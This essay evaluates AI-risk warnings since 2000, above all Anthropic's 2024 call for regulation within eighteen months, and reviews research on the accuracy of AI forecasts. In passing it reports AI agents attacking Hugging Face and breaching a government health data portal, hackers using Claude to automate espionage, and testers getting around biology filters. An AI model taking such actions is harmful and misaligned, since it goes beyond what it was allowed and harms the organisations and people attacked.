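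The other reading is that political openings come and go. An administration that had dismissed talk of safety in Paris was discussing AI incidents with China by 2026. It changed course because models had become visibly more dangerous and there had been real incidents, not because of another summit declaration. The incidents included the July attack on Hugging Face, and VOA reports that Australia also accused an OpenAI agent of breaching a government health data portal.

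International cooperation on AI safety resumed in 2026, but in a narrower form. The talks involve two governments, the United States and China, down from the 28 that signed the Bletchley declaration. Their main practical project is a channel for reporting incidents, many of which will already have done harm, whereas Bletchley's was to find problems before models were released. The talks also depend heavily on Trump and Xi personally. Trump, who has two years left in office, told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem as long as the two of them were in charge.

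How long an opening lasts matters as much as whether another will come. About fifteen months passed between Bletchley and Paris, and about fifteen more before Trump and Xi agreed to talk in Beijing. A government can easily set up a testing institute in that time, and the British one continued after the political mood changed. A treaty that needs three years of steady support would take too long, unless negotiators can keep working after their leaders lose interest. The second reading is therefore more convincing for institutes and talks, which governments can restart when they are alarmed. It is less reassuring for binding rules, because short openings may never last long enough to finish them.

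## Anthropic's eighteen-month deadline of October 2024

Unlike most of the politicians who warned that time was short, Anthropic set a deadline. In *The case for targeted regulation*, posted on 31 October 2024, it wrote that governments should "urgently take action on AI policy in the next eighteen months" and that "the window for proactive risk prevention is closing fast." The eighteen months end on 30 April 2026.

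This is the easiest of the well-known warnings to check, because Anthropic named who must act, what they should do and by when. It urged governments to act within eighteen months, but it gave no probability and never wrote that the window would shut on the last day. Still, there is little reason to set that deadline unless acting later would be worse, so it is fair to hold the company to 30 April 2026. The word "proactive" implies that the window shuts once a danger has arrived, because governments can then only react to it.

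### The evidence and the three requests

Anthropic based its urgency mainly on test scores. The scores it cited on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, rose from 1.96 per cent in October 2023 to 49 per cent a year later. Those on the hardest section of GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, rose from 38.8 to 77.3 per cent in under a year, while human experts score 81.2. Anthropic's own testers had found that models could already help with many hacking tasks. The company conceded that a model gave someone seeking a weapon only slightly more help than existing software and the internet, but thought this advantage was growing fast.

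These figures show rapid progress in coding and science, but they do not measure progress towards a catastrophe. They also do not show why governments had eighteen months rather than twelve or thirty. Anthropic admitted that it did not know exactly when the real dangers would arrive.

It made three requests:

1. **Transparency.** Companies should have to publish a safety policy and the results of risk tests on each new generation of models, and someone should be able to verify what they publish.
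2. **Incentives for better practices.** A company could satisfy the first request with a very weak policy, so governments should also push companies towards policies that work. Anthropic was unsure how.
3. **Simplicity.** Rules should be narrow and easy to understand, because burdensome ones would discredit the whole effort.

Anthropic based its proposals on its own Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since September 2023, which requires stronger precautions as models reach defined levels of dangerous ability. The company wanted a federal law but feared that Congress would be too slow, so it proposed state laws as a backstop. California's legislature had already passed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, but Governor Newsom vetoed it a month before the post.

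Anthropic also warned that if governments delayed, they might end up with "poorly-designed, knee-jerk regulation" that held back progress and still failed to prevent harm.

### The forecast behind the deadline

Anthropic based the deadline on an older forecast. It said that about a year earlier it had warned of real risks from hacking and from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons within two to three years. It now believed these risks were substantially closer.

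The forecast dates from 25 July 2023, when Dario Amodei told a US Senate subcommittee that within two to three years people might be able to misuse AI for large-scale destruction, particularly through biology (*Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, 2023). He drew on a study described in Anthropic's *Frontier Threats Red Teaming for AI Safety*, in which biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours probing the company's model for harmful information. The model could supply some of the difficult steps towards a biological weapon, but incompletely and unreliably. Amodei extrapolated from this and saw a substantial risk that later models would supply all the missing steps if nobody added safeguards. Anthropic was already describing that period as "our window" to deal with such risks before they became acute.

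Counted from the testimony, the range runs from 25 July 2025 to 25 July 2026, so the deadline of 30 April 2026 falls near its end. A law signed that day would have had less than three months to take effect before the range ended, and it would have been too late if the danger came in 2025. Anthropic seems to have told governments to finish at about the time it expected the danger, leaving little time for a law to take effect.

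Amodei had also asked for more in 2023 than Anthropic did fifteen months later, when it asked mainly for disclosure. He wanted the law to require safety tests during training and before release, and to keep a model off the market unless it passed. He accepted that this might slow AI development substantially.

### When the dangers arrived

The first official warnings were about biology, and companies issued them about their own products. In March 2025, Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) reported "early warning" signs but judged that models were still below the company's thresholds for serious risk. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections two months later because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain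 biological weapons.

OpenAI followed on 17 July 2025, eight days before the two years were up. Its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) classed a new model as "High" in biological and chemical capability under the company's own safety rules. This was OpenAI's first such classification, according to Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*.

Neither company claimed to have shown that the danger was real. OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and Anthropic was still working out whether Claude Opus 4 needed the extra protection. The tests may also not measure the risk well. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that some questions resemble a science quiz more than laboratory work, and that models now score so highly on most of the public multiple-choice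 tests that the results provide little information.

In June 2026, a month before his three years ran out, Amodei wrote that biological risks "may soon follow" those from hacking. By his own account, the danger he had stressed most was still in the future. That part of the forecast remains unproven and was probably somewhat early.

The forecast about hacking did much better. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected suspicious activity by users of Claude, which it made public on 13 November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic reveals first reported ‘AI-orchestrated cyber espionage’ campaign using Claude* (2025), the company believed hackers sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to automate large parts of an attack on about 30 organisations, with little human involvement. This was actual misuse rather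 than a test result, though the account of how much the AI did comes from Anthropic.

On 7 April 2026, 23 days before the deadline, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The company says the model found thousands of serious flaws in software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the British government's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute), reported a step up over earlier models, with the clearest gains in simulated multi-stage attacks. In November 2025 the institute had estimated that AI's hacking ability was doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened this to 4.7 months, and then Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exceeded even the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. It is not clear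 whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

Some sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports one of their arguments, that GPT-5.5 did as well as Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests. That is a good reason to doubt that Mythos Preview was unique, but it doesn't count against the forecast, because the danger has still arrived if two companies' models pose it.

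The espionage came to light about two years and two months after the testimony, and Mythos Preview appeared after two years and eight months. Both fall within Amodei's range, so he was right about when hacking would become a danger. The dates Musk gave in 2014 and Yudkowsky gave in 2000 were far less accurate.

### What governments did in time

The measures below run from those already in force on 30 April 2026 to those that came later or not at all.

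| Measure | Signed or adopted | In force | Position on 30 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for general-purpose models | June 2024 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | In force, but adopted before Anthropic's post |
| California's SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | 1 January 2027 | Signed, not yet in force |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Passed in "early 2026", according to Amodei | Unconfirmed | Unclear |
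| White House accord | 29 September 2026 | Voluntary | Five months late |
| Comprehensive US federal law | None by 2 December 2026 | None | Missing |

The EU's AI Act imposes the most demanding duties in force. Developers of the most powerful models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. But the EU adopted the Act before Anthropic named its deadline, so the warning cannot have prompted it. On the day of the deadline, the European Commission could not yet fine developers of general-purpose models for breaking these rules.

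California's SB 53 is the best evidence that a government did what Anthropic asked. It requires large developers to publish a safety policy, follow it and report serious incidents. New York's law is similar but does not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The evidence from Illinois is less clear. Amodei lists the state's SB 315 among the laws Anthropic helped to pass, but the proposals Anthropic published with his essay name only California and New York as states that already required developers to publish their safety policies.

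The state laws largely met the first request, but they left out regular checks by independent evaluators, which Anthropic was still asking for in June 2026. They are also fairly narrow, as Anthropic had wanted. They did much less to meet the second request.

Congress passed nothing comparable, and much of the federal effort during the eighteen months sought to override state AI laws. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on those laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". None of these moves was a statute (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can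 Erase State AI*, 2026).

A serious federal bill came only after the deadline. On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits and let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

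In November Trahan proposed letting stronger state laws stand. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) notes that Obernolte had not agreed to her changes and that she may go ahead without him. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that states were still acting without a comprehensive federal law at the start of December.

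The White House accord is weaker than any of the laws because no one can enforce it in court. Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, signed it on 29 September 2026. The companies promised internal controls and an external auditor, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). An auditor might provide some of the verification Anthropic wanted in 2024.

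### Amodei's own review

In his June 2026 essay, Amodei did not return to the eighteen-month figure, but he worried that governments' early actions were "at least a year out of step" with AI's progress. He argued that disclosure had been the right policy while the risks were uncertain. Now that the risks had arrived, he wanted binding rules modelled on aviation safety.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes that developers test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated AI research. Independent evaluators would review the results, companies would publish a risk report at least every six months, and fines would rise with global revenue. Governments could stop a company from deploying a dangerous model. These proposals are much closer to what Amodei asked the Senate for in 2023 than to what Anthropic asked for in 2024.

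Amodei defended the milder requests by arguing that a strict law written in 2023 or 2024 might have missed the real risks. This is the early half of the Collingridge dilemma, when a technology's harms are still hard to predict. He had seen the same problem with Anthropic's own voluntary rules. If a company fixes a list of safety requirements for future models, he wrote, requirements that turn out to matter little may well take up 95 per cent of the effort, while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list. Changing a law is much harder than rewriting a company's list.

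His own testimony weakens this argument. In 2023 he told senators that tests should cover biology, hacking and the ability of AI systems to escape control, which are three of the four dangers in the 2026 framework. A law based on his testimony would have targeted the right dangers, though it might have required the wrong tests, as the trouble with the biology tests suggests. But he proposed that NIST, a standards agency, oversee the testing, and an agency can replace a bad test without waiting for Congress.

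Amodei's two judgements also imply that governments had very little time to act. If a strict law written in 2024 would have come too early, and the actions of June 2026 were at least a year late, the right moment was roughly the first half of 2025, when Congress was debating whether to forbid the states to act. Amodei does not draw this conclusion, and "out of step" is a loose phrase, but taken at face value it means that the deadline of April 2026 was too late.

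### Did the window close?

The claim was premature if the action meant passing the kind of rules Anthropic described. Governments could still pass them after 30 April 2026, and in some ways it had become easier. The arrival of the danger, which should have ended the chance for early action, had brought more support for regulation. In May, Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law over the objections of a technology trade group. In June, Amodei called policymakers' new willingness to act a "unique window of opportunity". In November, 56 per cent of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

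The claim was right if the action meant having rules in force before AI became dangerous at hacking. This assumes the danger began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. California's law took three months to come into force, so a governor had to sign one like it by early January 2026. New York's needs about a year, so a governor had to sign one like that by about April 2025. No law signed in May 2026 could have governed how Anthropic prepared or released that model. Governments could still act in time on the risks from biology and loss of control, which Amodei described in June as yet to come.

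"Partly averted" is harder to defend. California and New York did act before the deadline, with Anthropic's support. But neither state's law let officials block a release, and nobody has identified a catastrophe that disclosure prevented. Anthropic made its own decision to launch a programme worth more than $100 million to secure important software against models like Mythos Preview.

Biology is a better case for "averted", because the 2023 forecast applied only if nobody added safeguards, and both Anthropic and OpenAI had added them by July 2025. But that verdict would require evidence that people tried to use these models to make a weapon and failed because of the safeguards. Anthropic reported that its filters made dangerous information harder to extract, though testers still found a few potentially effective ways around them. This is evidence that the filters have some effect, but it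 doesn't show that they have stopped an attack.

Anthropic appears to have been about right on when AI would become dangerous at hacking, but premature in suggesting that the chance to regulate would be gone by then. It is too early to judge its prediction of hasty, badly designed laws. Congress has passed none of the drastic bills now before it, such as one from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar that would pause advanced AI development until the government creates a safety agency.

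### The company's interests

Anthropic had a lot to gain from the rules it proposed. It already had a safety policy like the one it wanted the law to require, so complying would have cost it less than it would have cost a rival starting from nothing. It argued in 2024 that common rules could lower the cost of doing business in many countries. When a company warns that its models are becoming dangerous, it also advertises how capable they are. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that the company published its 2026 proposals while it was preparing to go public and fighting the Pentagon in court.

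On the other hand, the 2026 rules would apply to Anthropic itself and let a government keep its products off the market. They would do little to keep out small newcomers, because they would cover only companies that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Anthropic's interests matter most where outsiders cannot check its evidence, as when it cited progress on "as-yet undisclosed systems" in 2024. They matter less for Mythos Preview, which the British institute tested.

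Anthropic's conduct raises a different doubt. Its Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit it not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped this pledge to pause in a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026, nine weeks before its deadline for governments and six weeks before it announced Mythos Preview. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In 2024, Anthropic had said that companies could follow such policies and remain competitive.

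The deadline may still have been sincere despite the change. A company that is afraid to stop while others continue has good reason to want a law that binds all of them, and Anthropic had written in 2024 that voluntary policies were not enough. But the change exposes a weakness in the laws that followed. California requires large developers to follow the safety policies they publish but sets no minimum standard for how strict those policies must be. A developer can therefore weaken an inconvenient policy and still comply, which is the problem Anthropic's second request was meant to solve.

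## Which warnings were premature, and why

The best-known warnings since 2000 have fared as follows:

| Speaker | Date | Deadline | What people would lose the chance to do | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, for the Singularity Institute | January 2000 | 2010, preferably 2005 | Build a superhuman AI before a nanotechnological war | Nobody built the weapons, and companies are still trying to build the AI | Premature |
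| Musk | November 2014 | 2019, or 2024 at most | Not stated | No catastrophe by either date | Unscorable; his forecast of danger failed on its most natural reading |
| LessWrong user | April 2022 | Weeks or months to begin | Win AI researchers over to limits on computing power | Campaigners reached far more people a year later | Premature; his forecast of danger stays open until 2029 |
| Yudkowsky | April 2022 and March 2023 | None | Prepare for superhuman AI | Still open | Unscorable |
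| Future of Life Institute | March 2023 | None | Not stated | No general pause; single companies halted work in 2026 | Unscorable |
| Von der Leyen | September 2023 | None | Guide AI responsibly | The European Parliament approved the AI Act six months later | Unscorable |
| Bletchley chair's summary | November 2023 | Roughly the end of 2024 | Act together before the next models | Testing continued, but a broad agreement became much harder | Premature for testing; arguably borne out for a broad agreement |
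| Anthropic | October 2024 | 30 April 2026 | Prevent the risks before they arrived | Governments could still pass laws, but AI had already become dangerous at hacking | Premature for passing laws; borne out for having them in force in time |
| Guterres | September 2025 | None | Shape AI through international rules | The United States and China began talks in 2026 | Unscorable |

Two of the nine warnings were premature. Whether another two were premature depends on which action the speaker had in mind. The remaining five can't be scored as claims that time to act was running out.

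The later warnings were more accurate about timing. Yudkowsky was off by at least sixteen years on nanoweapons, Musk was off by perhaps only a year or two on AI capable of serious harm, and Anthropic was about right on hacking. But three cases are too few to show a trend, and Anthropic had an easier task because it was predicting two or three years ahead rather than ten.

Speakers did worse at judging how long people would still be able to act. After a warning's deadline had passed, people could still campaign, legislators could still pass laws and institutes could still test models, though sometimes too late to prevent the first harm. The main exception is the chance to reach a broad agreement between governments.

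### Why the table gives no failure rate

The percentage of warnings that were premature depends on how the unscorable and mixed verdicts in this table are counted. Two of the nine claims were premature, or 22 per cent. Excluding the five unscorable claims raises the figure to 50 per cent, and also counting the two mixed verdicts as failures raises it to 100 per cent.

The nine cases are not independent either. Two are Yudkowsky's, and the April 2022 LessWrong post appeared a few days after one of his, on a website his institute had created. Four date wholly or partly from 2023, when people were reacting to the same few models.

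People also remember dramatic warnings better than cautious ones. The LessWrong user who posted Musk's comment in *Musk on AGI Timeframes* noticed that his dates were sooner than most, which is a good reason to repeat them. Some famous forecasts may not be genuine. Muehlhauser (2016), who had by then left MIRI, tracked down the sources of many old AI predictions for the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder of AI safety research. In one often-cited example, a 1970 Life magazine article by Brad Darrach quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it. Darrach also got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald", and claimed that the robot Shakey could explore the moon for months without instructions, though it could barely get down a straight corridor.

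Many computer scientists expected slower progress. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI, 27 per cent expected human-level AI within twenty years, and 42 per cent thought it would take more than fifty.

The record so far is also biased against forecasts that human-level AI would arrive soon. There is still no agreement that anyone has built it, and until there is, only forecasts that were too early can be proved wrong. Someone who said in 1970 that it would arrive in 1990 was wrong, but someone who said 2090 cannot yet be proved wrong, even if the right answer turns out to be 2030. Every forecast settled so far therefore counts in the sceptics' favour, and would do so even if they were about to be proved badly wrong.

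### Where the deadlines went wrong

Some deadlines began as goals, and it is a mistake to read a goal as a forecast. John McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade, according to the roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Muehlhauser quotes as evidence of early optimism. Yudkowsky's date of 2005 also began as a goal, though he came to believe it. In January 2001, he explained that he had once pictured the Singularity as a distant day when all of humanity would pool its computing power. Then he decided that he could build the AI himself, and he began to treat his own plan as a forecast.

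Yudkowsky was also watching the wrong technology. He brought his date forward partly because of progress in nanotechnology, but the machines he expected never came. Early AI researchers made a similar mistake about chess. Many of them thought that whoever worked out how to play great chess would have reached the core of human intelligence. A computer eventually beat the world champion, but the winning program could do almost nothing else. A forecast date is of little use when the forecaster is wrong about how the danger will arise, even if a different technology later produces something just as bad.

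Anthropic's mistake was to treat the date when the danger might arrive as the last date when acting would be useful. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, told a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards (text in Vinge (1993), *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*). He said that year that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030, and Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, kept to the same range. That range was for the arrival of the danger, so a reader who believed him and thought preparations would take ten years had to start by 1995 to be ready for the earliest date. Starting in 2020 would have been enough only if the danger came in 2030.

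Much of the mixed verdict on Anthropic's warning comes from confusing the last date for preventing a danger with the last date for passing laws about it. Anthropic's deadline was too late for prevention, but it looked premature afterwards because legislatures can still pass laws long after a danger has appeared.

Several speakers treated an opportunity as if no other would follow. The LessWrong user's chance to reach AI researchers came again a year later, and the American government's interest in AI risk revived after Paris. Britain had earlier reversed its position on AI research. It ended support in all but two universities after the critical Lighthill report of 1973, then restored the money in the 1980s after another report. British researchers still lost about a decade of funding, and a safety measure might be needed sooner than that.

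Urgency can also bring in money and recruits. Yudkowsky's message announcing *The Plan to Singularity* said that the plan estimated how much it would cost to get started, and the next sentence gave the target of 2010. People raising money to build AI have felt the same pressure. Patrick Winston, a senior AI researcher, admitted in 1982 that when funding was scarce, he and his colleagues had become "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration".

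AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* gives a rough idea of how far public statements differ from private opinion. It compares people who chose to publish a date for human-level AI with people from similar groups who answered surveys. About half the surveys gave later dates than the public statements, and the rest gave about what one would expect. The overall difference was on the order of a decade. People with surprising views may be keener to publish them, but the groups were small and only loosely matched.

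A motive to exaggerate does not make a claim false. Anthropic stood to gain from its warning, and Yudkowsky seems to have fully believed his, but Anthropic's forecast was much better.

### What studies of AI forecasts have found

Most of the systematic evidence comes from a collection of 257 predictions about AI, going back to 1950, that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter assembled for the Singularity Institute. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint when a forecaster gave a range and the named year when a forecaster gave it a 50 per cent chance.

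Armstrong and Sotala had reasons to expect poor forecasts before they examined any. Experts judge best when a task repeats, when they can break it into parts, and above all when they quickly learn whether they were right. Nobody forecasting human-level AI had ever seen it built. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished hard work from insight. Project managers can often estimate reasonably well how long hard work will take, but nobody can predict when an insight will come. Mathematicians, for example, rarely predict when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous nineteenth-century problem. Yet many AI forecasters worked out when computers would match the brain's processing power and assumed that intelligence would follow, without showing that it would require no new insights.

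The predicted dates varied widely, and experts often differed by fifty years, but there was a cluster between 16 and 25 years after the forecasts were made. That range included 21 of the 62 forecasts that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert (34 per cent) and 13 of the other 33 (39 per cent). The 15 forecasts whose dates had already passed followed much the same pattern.

I. J. Good, a mathematician who predicted that machines would design ever better machines, repeatedly forecast advanced machine intelligence roughly two decades ahead. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take about 20 years. In 1962 he named 1978, 16 years away, and by 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, 24 years away.

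Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts had predicted no better than anyone else. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, discovered that this finding came from a spreadsheet error. Armstrong and Sotala had read one column as "expert or not", but it recorded how each person had reached the prediction. Predictions based on expert intuition went in one group and those based on an argument or a model went in the other, so the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks each appeared in both. Sotala, in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, acknowledged the mistake and noted that Grace could find it because he and Armstrong had published their data.

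Armstrong then sorted the forecasts by who had made them:

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

People working directly on AGI expect it much sooner than other AI researchers do. They may know more, but people who think AGI is close also have more reason to work on it. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) guesses that the optimism of people who become experts makes the median predicted date around two decades earlier.

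The cluster survived the correction, at least among people in the field and futurists. It looks like a bias, since a date about twenty years away is near enough to make the work seem important and distant enough that nobody will check it soon. But a consistent person could also give such dates for ever. Suppose someone thinks that human-level AI has the same chance *p* of arriving in any given year. The date by which it has even odds of having arrived is always twenty years away if

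(1 − *p*)²⁰ = 0.5, so *p* ≈ 3.4 per cent

Suppose a forecaster thinks that an event that hasn't happened yet has the same chance of happening each year. The forecaster can then move the predicted date back by a year after each uneventful year, without being dishonest or making an error. That belief would be odd for someone who thinks the field is making progress, because the yearly chance ought to rise. AI Impacts found weak evidence that forecasters prefer dates about twenty years ahead, and little evidence that bias was the cause.

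The collection has other weaknesses. AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey results and other unsuitable entries and added some missing ones, which left 65 forecasts with the same median year, 2030. The midpoint rule puts "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" fifty years apart, though the speakers probably meant much the same thing. Muehlhauser noticed that about 70 per cent of the remaining forecasts came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and people whom the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Contractors working with MIRI had searched for the forecasts, and people with other contacts might have found quite different ones.

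Muehlhauser found one main period when AI researchers were optimistic about building human-level machines, from 1956 to about 1973, which also weakens the common story that they have promised such machines repeatedly. Even in that period, some predictions were weaker than they sound when quoted. Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do, but in the same passage he expected people to keep the advantage in many jobs. By the mid-1970s most researchers had realised how hard the problem was. The boom of the 1980s was mainly about expert systems, programs that imitated a specialist's decisions in one narrow field. Wang and Potter's search found only three individual forecasts of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992.

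These studies are a better guide to forecasts of AI than to claims that time to act is running out. A person can be unable to predict the arrival of human-level AI twenty years ahead and still be right that a law takes three years to pass.

### Do forecasters expect AI just in time to save them?

Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab linked convenient dates to the forecasters' own lifespans. For a talk in 1993, she collected public predictions of when people would be able to upload their minds into computers, and compared them with the years in which the forecasters would turn seventy. Her colleague Brooks recalled that the years matched in every case. In *The Maes-Garreau Point* (2007), Kevin Kelly of Wired magazine turned the idea into a general law that most hopeful predictions about future technology fall just within the forecaster's own lifetime. He named it after Maes and Joel Garreau, a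 journalist who had noticed the same tendency.

The evidence for the Maes-Garreau law is thin. Maes did not keep her data. Kelly gathered predictions of the Singularity, but only half gave a date the forecaster could expect to live to see, even though he generously assumed that everyone would live to 100. By that measure, a forty-year-old who says "within fifty years" fits the law, whatever the reason for choosing that date.

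Armstrong and Sotala tried a stricter test on 55 forecasts, and only 12 (22 per cent) put AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the law were true, older people would also expect AI sooner than younger people do, because they have less time left. But AI Impacts found a correlation of −0.017 between age and expected waiting time, which is practically none. Yudkowsky is a good counterexample. In 2001, when he was twenty-one, he expected the Singularity in about seven years, decades before he could expect to die.

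AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* allows that the law might still hold for uploading, which would save the forecaster from death more directly than human-level AI would. The law explains warnings even less well, because a person may hope to live to see immortality but has no such reason to expect a catastrophe in their lifetime.

### Assurances that there was plenty of time

Saying there is no hurry is also a claim about time, that people can delay some action without losing much. Assurances precise enough to check against what happened are hard to find. Muehlhauser suspects that many early AI scientists doubted rapid progress but had less reason than the optimists to write about it.

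Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, said in 2015 that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. Jezebel's *The case against killer robots* quotes him as saying that AI might turn evil in hundreds or perhaps thousands of years, but that this was too far away for him to know how to work on it productively. He repeated the comparison at a conference in San Francisco in March 2016. Fortune (2016) reported that he did not object to committees studying the question but did not want to sit on one. A year later at Stanford, he gave the same timescale for AI becoming sentient and said that talk of evil AI was distracting people from job losses, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017).

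Ng's forecast still holds if read literally, since nobody has shown that any AI is sentient. But he chose the wrong condition, because OpenAI's models did not have to be evil or sentient to attack Hugging Face in July 2026, eleven years after his remark. If the worry was that AI systems would do serious harm nobody had asked for, his timescale was too long by centuries.

Ng's practical advice is easier to defend. In 2015 there were no modern large language models to test, and much of the safety work possible then may have been of little use later. Ord had made a similar point the year before about specific research on distant risks. Still, by 2024 two governments had institutes testing models for dangerous abilities, so people learned to work on the problem within a decade. Ng did not change his mind. *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* called fears of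 catastrophe "vastly overhyped".

A century is another common estimate. Byron Reese gave it in 2018, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had done so earlier in *The Singularity Is Far*, a reply to Kurzweil that conceded superintelligent AI might be possible in a century. Such round numbers may mean little more than "not in my lifetime". They take much longer to check than the optimists' estimates of twenty years, and they deserve as much suspicion.

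Some sceptics did better. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the RAND Corporation, that the AI methods of the day would not lead to human-like intelligence. Muehlhauser, who had expected a poor report, thought that Dreyfus had been largely right about those methods, for roughly the right reasons, and that AI researchers had hardly answered him. Because Dreyfus criticised particular methods, readers could tell that his assurance needed another look when researchers changed their methods, whereas Ng and Reese gave their readers no such signal.

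### How forecasters did after 2022

Forecasts that give probabilities are much easier to score than those that don't. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, held a tournament for 169 experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events. One question asked when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance and the experts 8.6 per cent.

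The other AI questions turned out much the same way. Across the Olympiad and three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7 per cent to the progress that occurred, and experts gave 24.6 per cent. The same advances in language models lie behind most of the four results, so they are not four separate surprises. General pessimism about technology cannot explain these low probabilities, because the same people were too optimistic about green energy. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be far cheaper by 2024 than it was.

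Individual forecasters in the tournament also failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. This weakens the case for relying on an expert's feel for a field, though groups can do better. Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, found that its own predictions about AI clearly outperformed simple baselines.

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a regular panel of experts and superforecasters. In late 2025 it asked them about a set of very hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI to solve 14 per cent of them in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. Soon afterwards OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent. The institute concluded in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) that its median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress.

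A reader's comment under the post gives a reason for some caution. The test had only fifteen problems at the time. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five, which was a real advance, but it looks smaller compared with the combined three than with the one each model solved alone. The tests in the 2022 tournament are better evidence that experts have been too slow, because they covered several subjects.

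According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, the panel's median expert expects AGI in 2050 if it arrives this century, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039. The superforecasters, who were more sceptical than the experts in 2022, now expect it slightly earlier, in 2047. If the experts are underestimating progress towards AGI as they did progress on the Olympiad, these dates are too late. Even then, the gloomiest forecasters would not necessarily be right about the danger. In the 2022 tournament, the people who did best on short-term questions were no more or less worried about human extinction than those who did worst.

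## How far past false alarms should discount a new warning

Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, has said that AI safety advocates have a "crying wolf problem". Companies keep releasing more powerful systems, the world does not end, and people start to discount the predictions. In Aesop's fable, the villagers had good reason to stop trusting the boy, but his lies were not evidence about whether there were wolves nearby. Critics of AI warnings often confuse the question of whether the people giving them are reliable with the question of whether the danger is real.

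### The case against the warnings

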